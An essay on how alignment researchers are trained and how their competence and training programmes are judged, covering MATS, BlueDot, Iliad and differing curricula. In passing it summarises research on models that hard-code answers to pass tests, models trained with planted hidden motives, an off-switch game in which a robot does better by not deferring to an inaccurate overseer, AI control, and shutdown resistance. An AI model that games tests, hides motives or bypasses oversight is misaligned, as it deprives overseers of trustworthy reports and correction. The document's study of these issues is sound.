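# Training Alignment Researchers: What to Teach and How to Judge Competence

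## What alignment researchers do, and what training and credentials claim to show

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. The field is small and young. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that technical AI safety research, the wider field that includes alignment, had the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. The work requires no licence, and employers have no common exam. Most newcomers learn through short courses, technical bootcamps and fellowships, which are funded, fixed-term placements where a trainee does a research project under a mentor. Those who run these programmes or hire from them must therefore judge competence without an agreed test.

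### Four kinds of work

Some alignment researchers train models under altered conditions and measure what the models learn. Language models trained on cheating answers tend to cheat later, and in *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested a way to reduce this. They trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programming problems whose answers hard-coded the value that the visible test expected. In other runs, they used the same answers but added an instruction to each problem asking for code that works only on the given test. They then tested the models on new problems without the instruction. The models trained with the instruction cheated less and solved more problems correctly, probably because they had learned to cheat on request rather than by default.

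The idea can be stated in one sentence, and most of the skill went into checking it. Wichers and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if it also passed two tests the model had never seen. They repeated each training run at least five times from different random starting points. They also tried irrelevant instructions, such as one forbidding the programming language C#. These worked much worse, so a change of wording between training and testing could not explain the result. They also reported that, in a related experiment on flattery, replacing "Behave as if" with "Respond as if" in one instruction destroyed much of the effect. The paper lists two mentored fellowships among its authors' affiliations, so it is also a fair sample of what good trainees produce.

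Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations to explain its behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this matters for safety because methods that look only at behaviour are not robust against a model that has learned to deceive. Language models turn text into long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an attempt to read them. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into English and another to rebuild the activation from the English, and scored them on how closely the rebuilt activation matched the original. To test the tool, they gave it to an auditor examining a model in which they had planted a hidden motive. The auditor found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than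 3% without the tool.

An interpretability researcher has to know how to check whether a readable explanation is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* examines a tool that describes a model's activations in words and then rebuilds the activations from that description. In one experiment, the tool was retrained on a small open model, starting from deliberately false explanations. The rebuilt activations captured 68% of the variation in the originals, against 70% for a normally trained version, yet under 1% of the tool's claims about the text were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal version. Anthropic's version for a much larger model did better (64% of its claims about a text's general theme were plausible), so the small model may exaggerate the problem, but a good reconstruction score does not guarantee a true explanation. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) finds a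 similar problem with features, the patterns that researchers pick out inside a model. Many features that look important because they accompany a behaviour are only partly its cause. To tell the difference, a researcher has to change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. METR, a non-profit organisation, times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. It uses the results to estimate a "50% time horizon", which Fithian (2026) defines in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* as the time people take to complete tasks that the AI solves with 50% probability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newest results on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

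Anyone who builds or uses such a test has to know how its final score was calculated. METR had taken the average time of the people who finished each task and ignored those who failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting the failures raised models' time horizons by 28 to 47%, while the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. The trend is therefore more reliable than the figure for any single model. Evaluators also need research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

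Theorists work out what would follow for any system that met certain conditions. A well-known example is the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley posed in 2016. A robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, and that the robot's only goal is the person's benefit. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always recognises a bad plan and stops it, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the robot does best by letting the person decide. If the person judges correctly only with probability p, waiting is worth 7p − 3(1 − p) = 10p − 3, so when p is below 0.7 the robot does better by acting at once.

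The algebra here is easy, but a competent theorist also notices that the comforting result depends on the overseer's accuracy, and asks whether real overseers are that accurate. It is much less clear what such a theorist should have studied. *How can I do conceptual, mathematical, or philosophical work on AI alignment?* tells newcomers that the area has no standard career path and that nobody has a good idea of the right prerequisites.

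### The usual route in

Experimental work has a more regular path. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide for people seeking full-time research jobs, estimates that over 80% of researchers in the field do empirical work. It divides the skill into general research (reading papers, designing experiments, noticing what is missing) and engineering (writing code that works and running the experiments). A newcomer first takes a reading course of about a week, such as BlueDot's, for an overview, then a technical course of about a month, such as ARENA's, on building and studying transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They then do one or more mentored fellowships of about three months, often a part-time unpaid one before a full-time paid one, before getting a job. The guide estimates that the whole transition takes the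 median person a year or more. People advance from one stage to the next mostly through written work, and a first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference counts for most.

Not everyone needs every step. The 80,000 Hours career guide *AI safety technical research* advises strong software engineers to apply for experimental jobs straight away. It suggests a machine learning doctorate from a top department for people who want to lead research, and describes very strong mathematicians as a good fit for theory.

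Formal entry requirements are low, but admission is competitive. Most of the programmes listed in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning. The *Roadmap* suggests, from anecdotal evidence, that the median person admitted to a full-time fellowship already has a first-author conference paper or something equivalent. There are exceptions. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is a first-person account of winning a place in 2026 with no machine learning experience on the applicant's résumé.

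None of this existed when the field began. Its first researchers were mostly philosophers and mathematicians who taught themselves. *A genealogy of AI safety* is a dataset of events in the field's history. Foundations and strategy make up 67% of its entries for 2005 to 2013 but only 6% for 2024 to 2026, although the compiler warns that the counts partly reflect which events were easy to collect. As late as 2020, the standard advice to beginners was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website for research posts, and to talk to researchers. The posts were in no particular order, and beginners could not easily tell the important ones from half-finished ideas. Shy people never asked for help, and researchers kept explaining the same basics to those who did.

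Organised training grew out of a reading group in Cambridge that kept losing newcomers who could not follow the discussion. Its organisers wrote an introductory curriculum with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student. The course moved online during the pandemic, and 230 people from around the world applied for its second run. Meanwhile, research was turning towards experiments on large language models, and new employers were appearing. *Timeline of AI safety* lists Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research among the organisations that started in 2021. MATS, a mentored fellowship, began late that year and has since supported over 500 researchers, according to *Applying to MATS*.

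### What a credential claims

A credential is any formal sign of competence, and credentials differ in how much they are meant to show. A certificate of completion records that someone attended a course and did the required work, without an independent test of what they learned. An office worker gets one for completing an online fire-safety course. Certification is a body's statement that a person has met a set standard, usually by passing an exam. The Project Management Institute certifies project managers this way, though many work without taking its exam. A licence is legal permission to practise, and a lawyer who represents clients in court without one breaks the law. Accreditation is approval of a training programme or certifying body, not of an individual. The American Bar Association accredits law schools, but graduating from one does not make someone a lawyer.

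Alignment courses mostly give certificates of completion. The *Roadmap* says that having one from BlueDot improves an applicant's chances at other programmes, which is plausible, but it gives no figures. A professorship or a senior industry job in AI is weak evidence that someone knows the alignment literature. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 people, two-thirds of them academics, in which only 47% said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. Fewer knew more specialised ideas such as scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. The safety researchers in the sample were in turn somewhat less familiar with machine learning concepts, though there were only about ten of them.

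### Judging whether training works

Employers care about a credential mainly because they hope it helps predict future work. Predictive validity is how well a test or judgement predicts later performance. A programme can measure it for interviews by keeping the scores, waiting a year or two, and comparing them with how well the fellows did. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. On a graph of interview scores and later performance, the points lie exactly on a rising line when r is 1, and a straight line is no help in predicting performance when r is 0. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in later performance that the line accounts for.

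The inoculation experiments give an example of checking a selection test against later results, with instructions in place of applicants. Wichers and colleagues wanted to pick good instructions before training, so they checked whether instructions that provoked more bad behaviour beforehand gave more protection afterwards. The correlations ran from 0.57 to 0.90, so the early test accounted for between about a third and four-fifths of the variation in protection. But three instructions that scored high on the early test did little good, and one that scored zero worked well. With one model, every instruction scored zero, so the test could not rank them. Fellowships have a milder form of this problem, because they observe the later performance only of people they admitted. If nearly all of those people scored high at interview, the correlation between their interview scores and later performance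 will usually be small, even if the interview did a good job of screening out weak applicants.

Later performance also needs a measure. Programmes use four, and all of them leave out something important:

- Self-rated skill, which trainees report before and after a course, misses whether they can actually do the work.
- Mentor ratings, a mentor's scored judgements of a fellow's work during the programme, miss how the fellow would do without that mentor.
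- Papers miss good work that never reached publication, and they do not show which of several authors had the ideas.
- Jobs miss how well people do the work once hired, and whether they would have found such jobs without the training.

The jobs alumni get are a flawed measure of what a program taught them, partly because of selection effects, which are differences in outcomes that come from who was admitted rather than what they were taught. A fellowship that picks people who already publish will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Measuring what the fellowship contributed requires knowing the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the training.

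A training programme's placement rate doesn't measure how many researchers it adds to the field. Suppose a programme admits 100 people and 80 of them work in the field three years later, but 60 of those 80 would have got there anyway through a doctorate, another course or a direct application. The programme can accurately advertise "80% placed", and its funder can accurately report "20 extra researchers". If the programme cost $4 million, the funder paid $50,000 for each person placed but $200,000 for each researcher added. This assumes that none of the 20 who ended up elsewhere would have joined the field without the programme. If five of them would have, the programme added only 15 researchers. A programme with a lower placement rate can add more researchers. If 100 complete beginners are admitted and 30 enter the field, only five of whom would have done so anyway, the programme has placed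 30% and, on the same assumption, added 25 researchers.

Real programmes can count the 80 but not the 60. *Applying to MATS* reports that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, almost exactly the invented figure, but it doesn't estimate where they would be without the programme. Asking the alumni helps only a little. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of 123 survey responses, cautions that successful alumni were more likely to answer and that their opinions of the programme's effect on them are not a controlled estimate.

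The most reliable remedy is to assign the help at random. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two AI models and gave them all the same programming task and eight hours to work on it. Participants with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older model achieved in eight. A fellowship with more good applicants than places could similarly hold a lottery and later compare the winners with the losers. Few selectors would like this, because they would have to turn away some of their favourite candidates. A lottery among only the borderline applicants would reduce that problem, but it would show the programme's effect only on people near the cut-off.

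## Three proposals for what newcomers should learn

Newcomers to alignment decide what to study mostly from the advice of people already working on it, and those people disagree. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency (roughly, what it takes for a system to pursue goals), recommends a very broad education in mathematics and science. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, recommends a month of basics and then small experiments. Employers interviewed by the MATS fellowship mostly wanted people who could run experiments for existing research plans. Wentworth remarks that researchers, himself included, tend to recommend the path they took.

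### A wide scientific education

Wentworth's *Study Guide* (2021) is for students who hope to work on technical problems that nobody yet understands. It starts with school subjects: programming, calculus, statistics, chemistry and physics. The next stage, foundations, covers several programming languages, data structures, linear algebra, mechanics and differential equations, multivariable calculus, convex optimisation (finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function), Bayesian probability, microeconomics and writing proofs. The guide then lists courses for an imaginary degree in alignment, including causality, information theory, machine learning, algorithms, biology, game theory, control theory and statistical mechanics.

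He reasons that if a field's own tools were good enough, its central problem would not still be a mystery. The missing idea probably has to come from outside the field, so a researcher should know of many tools and roughly when each one applies. He thinks the first course or two in a subject gives most of that benefit. He includes biology because evolution has produced many systems that pursue goals, and economics because he expects a good theory of agency to involve something like markets. He suggests practising carrying ideas between fields by keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them.

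Wentworth sets no timetable and doesn't expect anyone to finish the list. He considers each subject a useful addition rather than a requirement. The foundations and the imaginary degree together have about two dozen headings. At one course per heading, a student taking four or five university courses a term would need nearly three years. Some subjects take longer than one course. Wentworth needed three textbooks and two courses to learn linear algebra well, followed by two more courses on linear systems.

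One reader objected that nobody could cover so much in a reasonable time and advised finding an established mentor instead. Another came back four years later, having studied roughly what Wentworth recommends. This reader had found the mathematics very useful for modelling the world but did not yet know whether it would help to improve the world.

### A month of basics, then projects

In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), Nanda assumes that the reader knows basic Python and some machine learning. He allows at most a month for the basics, during which the newcomer codes a small transformer from scratch and becomes fluent in linear algebra. He also wants newcomers to know some basic probability, information theory, optimisation and vector calculus, and advises against studying other mathematics except for fun.

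The newcomer should also learn four techniques well enough to program them:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a concept from a model's activations.
- Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another, to find out which of them change the answer.
- A sparse autoencoder splits activations into a larger set of features, in the hope that people can interpret each one.
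- Collecting the texts that activate a feature most strongly gives a first guess at what it represents.

The newcomer spends the next two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. In a typical project, they reproduce a published result, such as the finding that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request, and then try it on a newer model. After that, they work in sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint, they review what went wrong and drop the project unless it is going very well.

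Nanda orders the skills by how quickly a learner finds out about mistakes. A bug in experimental code can show up within minutes, while feedback on when to abandon a line of research takes weeks and feedback on ideas takes months. He therefore tells beginners to practise the skills with fast feedback and to get their ideas by extending someone's paper or asking a mentor. To develop research taste faster, he suggests that trainees write down what they expect a mentor to say before a meeting and then compare, or stop after a paper's introduction and predict its methods and results.

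### What employers told MATS

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports on 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. It describes the people employers want, so readers have to infer what a curriculum should include.

They sort researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Connectors develop new ideas that link theory to experiments. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to manage people and projects. Safety teams at the large AI companies put iterators first, as did organisations with fewer than ten staff. Those with 10 to 30 staff put amplifiers first. Small organisations had little demand for connectors, because most existed to pursue their founder's idea.

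The three types need different preparation. To train iterators, yams and colleagues would give people with proven technical ability a problem, a community and many experiments to run. Even a capable outsider may need six months or more to acquire the specialised knowledge. Connectors need to read widely and argue regularly with other researchers, and may produce little for a long time. Amplifiers mostly learn management in ordinary jobs, and can pick up the background from a course such as BlueDot's or ARENA's.

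A commenter compared asking organisations how many connectors they need to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. This seems to me a fair limit on what anyone should conclude from the evidence, because employers know which vacancies they have but are badly placed to judge whether the field needs a research direction that nobody has started. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team added that managers were its most important vacancy, and that research engineers mattered more than the interviews suggested. One of the report's authors replied that a manager makes room for five to ten more iterators, so a fellowship should still train more iterators than managers.

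MATS repeated the exercise with 23 interviews in late 2025. Organisations still preferred iterators, but most technical ones expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems do more routine experimental work. They described research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Training planned around the most common vacancy in 2024 may therefore not match what employers expect to need.

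### One trainee on each plan

Suppose a physics graduate who writes basic Python has three months to study full time. She already knows linear algebra, mechanics and differential equations. Only Nanda gives a timetable, so the other two columns are guesses at how she might divide her time. The last column assumes she wants to become an iterator and has found a mentor.

| | Wentworth | Nanda | yams and colleagues |
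|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Convex optimisation; five chapters of a textbook on Bayesian probability | Code a transformer; practise the four techniques; read one paper closely | Improve her programming; join a mentor's existing project |
| Month 2 | Causality and information theory; build a neural network from scratch | Five or six projects of a few days each, starting with a replication | Run experiments from the mentor's list; discuss the results with other researchers |
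| Month 3 | Game theory and cell biology; blog posts explaining what she has learned | Two or three sprints; write up the best one | Design follow-up experiments; help to write the paper |

On Wentworth's plan, she finishes having studied seven new subjects and written some clear explanations of other people's ideas, but probably has no result of her own. On Nanda's, she has several abandoned projects and one piece of research that a stranger can judge, but she may know no game theory. The iterator's three months resemble Nanda's, except that someone else chose the question. Either experimental plan would probably help her more with her next application, because both give her research to show, and the iterator's also gives her a mentor who can vouch for her. The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 gave more weight to a trusted colleague's endorsement than to publications. These hiring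 preferences don't settle which plan would make her a better researcher in ten years.

### Breadth or quick feedback

The two guides are more similar than they appear. Wentworth learned most of his subjects because they were relevant to a problem that interested him, and he tells readers to play with each tool on their own problems. Nanda also prefers breadth to depth during the first month. They disagree about how much to learn before attempting research and whether distant subjects are worth the time.

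Wentworth's argument supports the claim that alignment needs tools from other fields, but not that each researcher has to learn all of them. The PIBBSS fellowship, whose parent organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, divides that knowledge among people. It pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics and political theory with alignment mentors for three months, and each fellow works on one project that connects their field to alignment. PIBBSS planned its first winter fellowship, on similar lines, for November 2026 to February 2027 in Cape Town. An evolutionary biologist in the programme knows far more biology than Wentworth's student would learn from two books and a course, though she depends on her mentor to see where it applies.

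The case for quick feedback also has a gap, because an experiment can show that a hypothesis is false but rarely shows that the question was unimportant. Nanda, for example, no longer recommends studying small models trained on artificial mathematical tasks, which he used to do himself, and he thinks the wave of minor improvements to sparse autoencoders is nearly over. The researchers involved had plenty of experimental feedback, but it still took several papers to find out that the work was leading to less than they had hoped. Since methods can go out of date this fast, newcomers have a reason to learn general tools such as linear algebra well and to avoid spending a year mastering whichever technique is popular.

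Theorists get less help from experiments. The off-switch game, in which a robot decides whether to let a person switch it off, uses a little probability and game theory, and a month of coding transformers would not lead anyone to it. When a reader asked Nanda how long to spend choosing a research area, he recommended trying a small project, but conceded that this helps less if the aim is to think deeply about how research would make AI safer.

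Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, teaches breadth first, in a short course. Iliad says students in its Intensive spend four weeks on 20 one-day modules, with about six and a half hours of learning a day and "more math and less coding" than at ARENA. The April 2026 course admitted 16 of 40 applicants. Iliad's published materials cover alignment, the theory of learning, interpretability, agency, and the limits of safety guarantees. Practical machine learning engineering and mechanistic interpretability get one day each.

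The module on reward learning gives an idea of the level. Developers often train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The students prove that this teaches the right objective if people choose by a particular rule, known as Boltzmann rationality. In its simplest form, the probability of choosing answer A over answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the values of the answers to the person choosing. If A is worth one point more than B, the person picks it 73% of the time, and a system that observes the 73% can work back to the one-point difference. But suppose people pick a flattering wrong answer over a correct one 73% of the time because they can't spot the mistake. The same calculation then scores the wrong answer a point higher. The students go on to discuss how real people depart from the rule, including the limits of their ability to judge difficult tasks.

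Spending one day on each topic also has drawbacks. Participants mostly liked the April course and recommended it, but some criticised the teaching or the choice of topics. The foundations are also disputed. The materials include the argument that an agent with inconsistent preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off, so any agent that reliably avoids such losses must act as if it were maximising some single measure of value. A reader who had published a criticism of this argument was surprised that the materials included it without citing the criticism.

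Iliad's announcement of its autumn 2026 programmes describes a three-month mentored research fellowship and a four-week course that start on the same day in the same building. Fellows can drop in on lectures. Both programmes select applicants by estimated mathematical strength.

Neither Wentworth nor Nanda compares trainees who followed different plans. Wentworth reasons mainly from his own career, and Nanda from his own and those of fellows he selected. Early projects still seem like the better choice for experimental work. A failed project takes a week and shows the trainee what to study next, whereas someone who starts with three years of courses may not find out until afterward that they dislike research. For theory, I would want trainees to learn considerably more mathematics first and to have people who know the subject read their arguments from the start.

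### Execution and understanding of risk

People also disagree about whether trainees need to understand what the field calls strategy, meaning how AI might cause a catastrophe and which research would help prevent it. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, argued about this with a critic in the comments on his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025).

The critic thought the typical MATS participant had been getting worse for several cohorts, and claimed that half the participants could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence by the end of the programme. In the critic's view, they might be better at machine learning than earlier fellows but would contribute less to the field. The critic blamed incentives. AI companies pay very well for machine learning skill, so a fellowship that leads to those jobs attracts people who want them, whatever they think about the risks.

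Kidd replied that fellows' technical ability had risen consistently, judging by mentor ratings, job placements and a coding test. MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. He rejected the claim about half the fellows. The critic then suggested that ratings were rising only because more mentors now cared solely about machine learning skill. Kidd agreed with much of this, writing that more and more mentors "primarily care about research execution ability (generally ML), not AI safety strategy knowledge". He thought this was good and noted that most of the technical mentors the critic admired seemed to believe people could learn strategy and research taste on the job.

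The critic accepted that people often can, but still worried about recruiting those who don't care deeply about the risk. The critic also doubted that most mentors, including those doing good research, know what matters most for the field. If the critic is right, fellows may not learn much about strategy from their mentors.

Another MATS mentor partly disagreed with both of them. He cared more about whether fellows wanted to understand deeply how intelligence works than about whether they worried about catastrophe. Most of the projects at a recent MATS poster session had looked shallow to him. He blamed this partly on fellows' need for visible results, and had started choosing people who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking.

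Kidd and the critic could both be right about the fellows. Better execution would raise fellows' coding scores, placements and ratings from mentors who value execution, even if their understanding of risk did not improve. A falling acceptance rate mainly shows that applications have grown faster than places. The critic's "half" is an impression from conversations. Neither offered a measurement of strategic understanding, though it would not be hard to get one. MATS could ask fellows at the start and end of the programme to explain in writing how their project might reduce a particular risk, and what result would persuade them that it doesn't. People from both sides of the argument could mark the answers without knowing who wrote them.

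Teaching strategy to people who would rather run experiments is harder. Kidd said that MATS had repeatedly tried workshops and reading groups, but that few fellows engaged with them. Yams and colleagues reported that fellows rated compulsory seminars lower than optional ones. Some of that difference is a selection effect, because people who expect to dislike an optional seminar don't attend or rate it. The ratings also measure how much fellows valued the seminars rather than how much they learned, and fellows might have learned something from seminars they resented.

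A fellow who joins an established project can do useful work with little understanding of strategy, because the mentor has already chosen the question. They need much more a year or two later, when they must choose between, say, making a monitoring tool slightly more accurate and testing whether a deceptive model could evade it. Employers seem to be moving towards this view. One recommendation from MATS's late-2025 interviews was that researchers should study forecasting, the economics of computing power, and which threats are plausible enough to work on.

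### Statistics, replication and research ethics

Wentworth includes a lot of probability, from school statistics to a long textbook on Bayesian theory, because he wants researchers to be able to model uncertain situations. He doesn't include experimental design, so a student who followed his list might know how to update a belief on new evidence but not how many training runs it takes to tell a real effect from luck. Nanda asks for less theory and gives more practical advice. He warns about sample sizes, tells beginners to compare their methods with strong alternatives, and wants them to record which predictions they made before seeing the results. Yams and colleagues don't discuss statistics as a subject.

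Only Nanda gives replication a substantial role. His trainees can start by reproducing a paper, and he advises them to share their code and to rewrite by hand any key experiment that an AI system mostly coded. As an example of what a check can uncover, he describes a group that developed a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The group thought the method worked by pushing the model's activations in a meaningful direction, but follow-up experiments showed that a random direction worked just as well if the push was strong enough to disrupt the model.

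Wentworth's list has nothing on replication, and Iliad's April course had no module on it. The signs yams and colleagues use to spot a good iterator could even discourage replication. They would pick the postdoctoral researcher with more papers or code contributions over another with equal time in academia and work of similar quality. A researcher who spent six months finding out that a well-known result was wrong might not be picked.

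Research ethics gets the least attention. Nanda insists that trainees be honest by admitting limitations, showing randomly chosen examples as well as flattering ones, and publishing negative results. Neither Wentworth nor yams and colleagues cover the subject, and Iliad's April course had no module on it. Yet alignment researchers run trials on human participants and train models to have hidden motives. Before doing such work, newcomers should learn how to get informed consent and who may have access to models with hidden motives.

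## BlueDot's reading and discussion course

Most newcomers start with something much shorter than any of these plans. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free online course that takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. It gives technical people an overview of the field's problems and methods so that they can choose one to work on. It doesn't try to teach Wentworth's mathematics or Nanda's coding, which would take more than 30 hours to learn.

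### Reading, writing and talking

For each of the six sessions, participants spend two to three hours on set readings and written exercises. They then join about eight others for a two-hour video call led by a facilitator with expertise in AI safety. Applicants need to know roughly how developers train language models, and a two-hour primer covers that.

The facilitator runs activities as well as asking participants what they thought of the reading. In one activity from 2024, each participant researched a topic beforehand and taught it to someone else before the whole group discussed it. Adam Jones, then BlueDot's technical specialist, reviewed that year's spring course in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*. Jones (2024) reported that participants consistently named this activity among their favourites. He also found that groups had more productive discussions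 when asked how to improve a safety proposal than when asked only to criticise it.

### The six units

The readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* explain why it is hard to specify what an AI system should do. A graduate should be able to describe specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its objective as written but not as intended. The cheating models in the inoculation experiments are an example.

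BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* covers ways of training safer models, starting with filtering the training data. It then introduces reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the main model to score well on those predictions. Iliad's students analyse this method mathematically, while BlueDot's graduates need only explain in words why it can teach a model to give answers that merely look good. The unit ends with proposals for scalable oversight, such as debate, in which two models argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge.

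BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* is about evaluations. One reading examines whether models that resist being shut down are trying to preserve themselves or were just given ambiguous instructions. Graduates should leave with the habit of looking for the more mundane explanation. Participants also spend an hour on how one AI company tests for safety. Those who choose Anthropic read its safety policy and two system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks.

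BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* covers interpretability, and its required readings include an article that calls the search for mechanistic explanations misguided. Participants also read about models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, and about audits that look for a hidden objective. By the end, they should be able to say what such an audit would and wouldn't establish. The course doesn't cover running one, and it lists ARENA's interpretability exercises as optional.

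BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* assumes training may have failed. It introduces AI control, which means setting a model's permissions and monitoring it so that it can do little damage even if it is working against its users. Another lesson covers harm to society, including AI-assisted coups and pandemics. In the last unit, participants spend nearly two hours choosing a focus and another hour writing a one-page plan.

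A graduate should therefore be able to follow a conversation between alignment researchers and explain why someone might work on control rather than interpretability. The 30-hour course includes very little that would show whether the graduate can get an experiment to work.

### What has changed since Ngo's version

Richard Ngo's original course gave much more of its time to the case for worrying about AI. According to *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, it began with an optional introduction to machine learning, then covered artificial general intelligence, goals and misalignment, and threat models before turning to methods such as learning from humans. Participants finished with several weeks on a project of their own.

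The current course has one unit on the problem and recommends a separate course, AGI Strategy, for the wider argument. Evaluations, company safety policies and defences for society now take up much of the course. Goal misgeneralisation, where a model learns a goal that fits its training but later diverges from the intended one, had its own session in 2023 but no longer does. No lesson covers the theory of agency, so a newcomer drawn to Wentworth's kind of work would see little of it here.

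Some of this follows from a redesign in 2025. BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* explains that the organisation interviewed more than 50 experts after OpenAI announced o3, a model whose reasoning ability surprised many of them. BlueDot settled on "defence in depth", the principle of layering several independent safeguards because any of them may fail. AI control benefited most from the redesign, although participants in the summer of 2024 had thought it one of the less relevant topics and Jones had considered dropping it.

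### The optional project

The project is now a separate course, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*. It takes 25 hours of work, and participants have a weekly one-hour check-in with an expert and about eight peers. They need to be comfortable with coding unless they do a written project, and everyone publishes the result. Graduates of the main course get priority.

Ivan Wiryadi's project from January 2026, which BlueDot Impact named an outstanding submission, gives an idea of what the best participants manage. Other researchers had trained linear probes to recognise high-stakes conversations from a model's activations. Wiryadi translated the test conversations into Indonesian and ran the probes without retraining them. On one model, Llama 3.1 8B, their score fell only from 0.905 to 0.896. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random high-stakes conversation above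 a random ordinary one. It had fallen far more, by between 6 and 13%, when the probes moved from artificial training conversations to more natural ones, and Wiryadi concluded that this was the more pressing problem. The project is the sort of small extension of a published result that Nanda recommends to beginners, and someone who doesn't know Wiryadi can judge it.

### Attendance and projects in 2024

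BlueDot's most detailed public figures come from two 2024 courses, which still included the project. Jones reported on the second in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (2024).

| Course | Attended the last learning session | Submitted a project | Submissions rated high quality | All participants with a high-quality project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 17% | not given | not given |
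| March 2024 | 74% | 36% | 42% | 15% |
| June 2024 | 67% | 50% | 56% | 28% |

The later retrospective gives the March attendance as 71%. Jones compares the March course with ordinary eight-week online courses, which 2 to 15% of people complete. The gap is large, but BlueDot chose its participants from applicants, while anyone can enrol in most of those other courses with a click.

The improvement in projects between March and June is harder to interpret. BlueDot kept the discussion groups together for the project phase, gave participants templates and examples of good work, and told them earlier how judges would score them. Any of these changes could have helped, but BlueDot also changed the judges. It had previously relied on its own staff, facilitators and contacts. In June it advertised for judges, gave applicants a short work test, and had those it accepted score projects on a rubric.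 If the new judges were more generous, the share of projects rated high-quality would have risen even if the work was no better. Having both sets of judges score a few of the March projects would have shown whether the new judges were more generous.

Most of the participants Jones interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques, and he thought the course taught knowledge very well. He thought it did "an okay, but not excellent job" of teaching skills. He judged that research taste had improved from poor to okay for most people, and he noted that participants often failed to grasp the catastrophic risks that motivate the field. These are a course organiser's impressions, though he was candid about the course's weaknesses. The comprehension questions could have provided firmer evidence, but participants marked their own answers.

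### Jobs

BlueDot's most careful job figures cover the 342 people it admitted in 2022. Staff looked up their careers in early 2024 and found that 123 (36%) were working roughly full time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course began. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already planned to enter the field. The other 20 had expressed no such interest when they applied, and BlueDot credited the course with most of their moves into AI safety.

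The course cost about £150,000, or £440 a student. That is roughly £1,200 for each alumnus in the field, but £7,500 for each person added if all 20 count. Some may not, because ChatGPT appeared between the application and the follow-up and drew many people to AI safety who had never taken a course. But the estimate also leaves out any benefit to the 85, some of whom said they had found good jobs sooner.

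More recent claims are vaguer. In 2025, BlueDot counted around 1,000 graduates in "high-impact jobs" out of about 5,000 people trained. Its current course page reports more than 10,000 people trained, with hundreds now working on making AI go well, which would be under 10%. Its home page advertises that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. All three figures could be true if BlueDot defined these roles differently each time, but without the definitions, nobody can tell whether the course has become better or worse at getting people into the field.

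*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist, criticises the 25% claim because it doesn't define an impactful role or give a denominator or method. None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison of its participants with the applicants it rejected. The auditor proposes comparing applicants who scored just above the admission cut-off with those who scored just below it, since the two groups should be nearly alike. The outcome would be how many in each group work full time on AI safety eighteen months later. Most fellowships are too small to do this alone.

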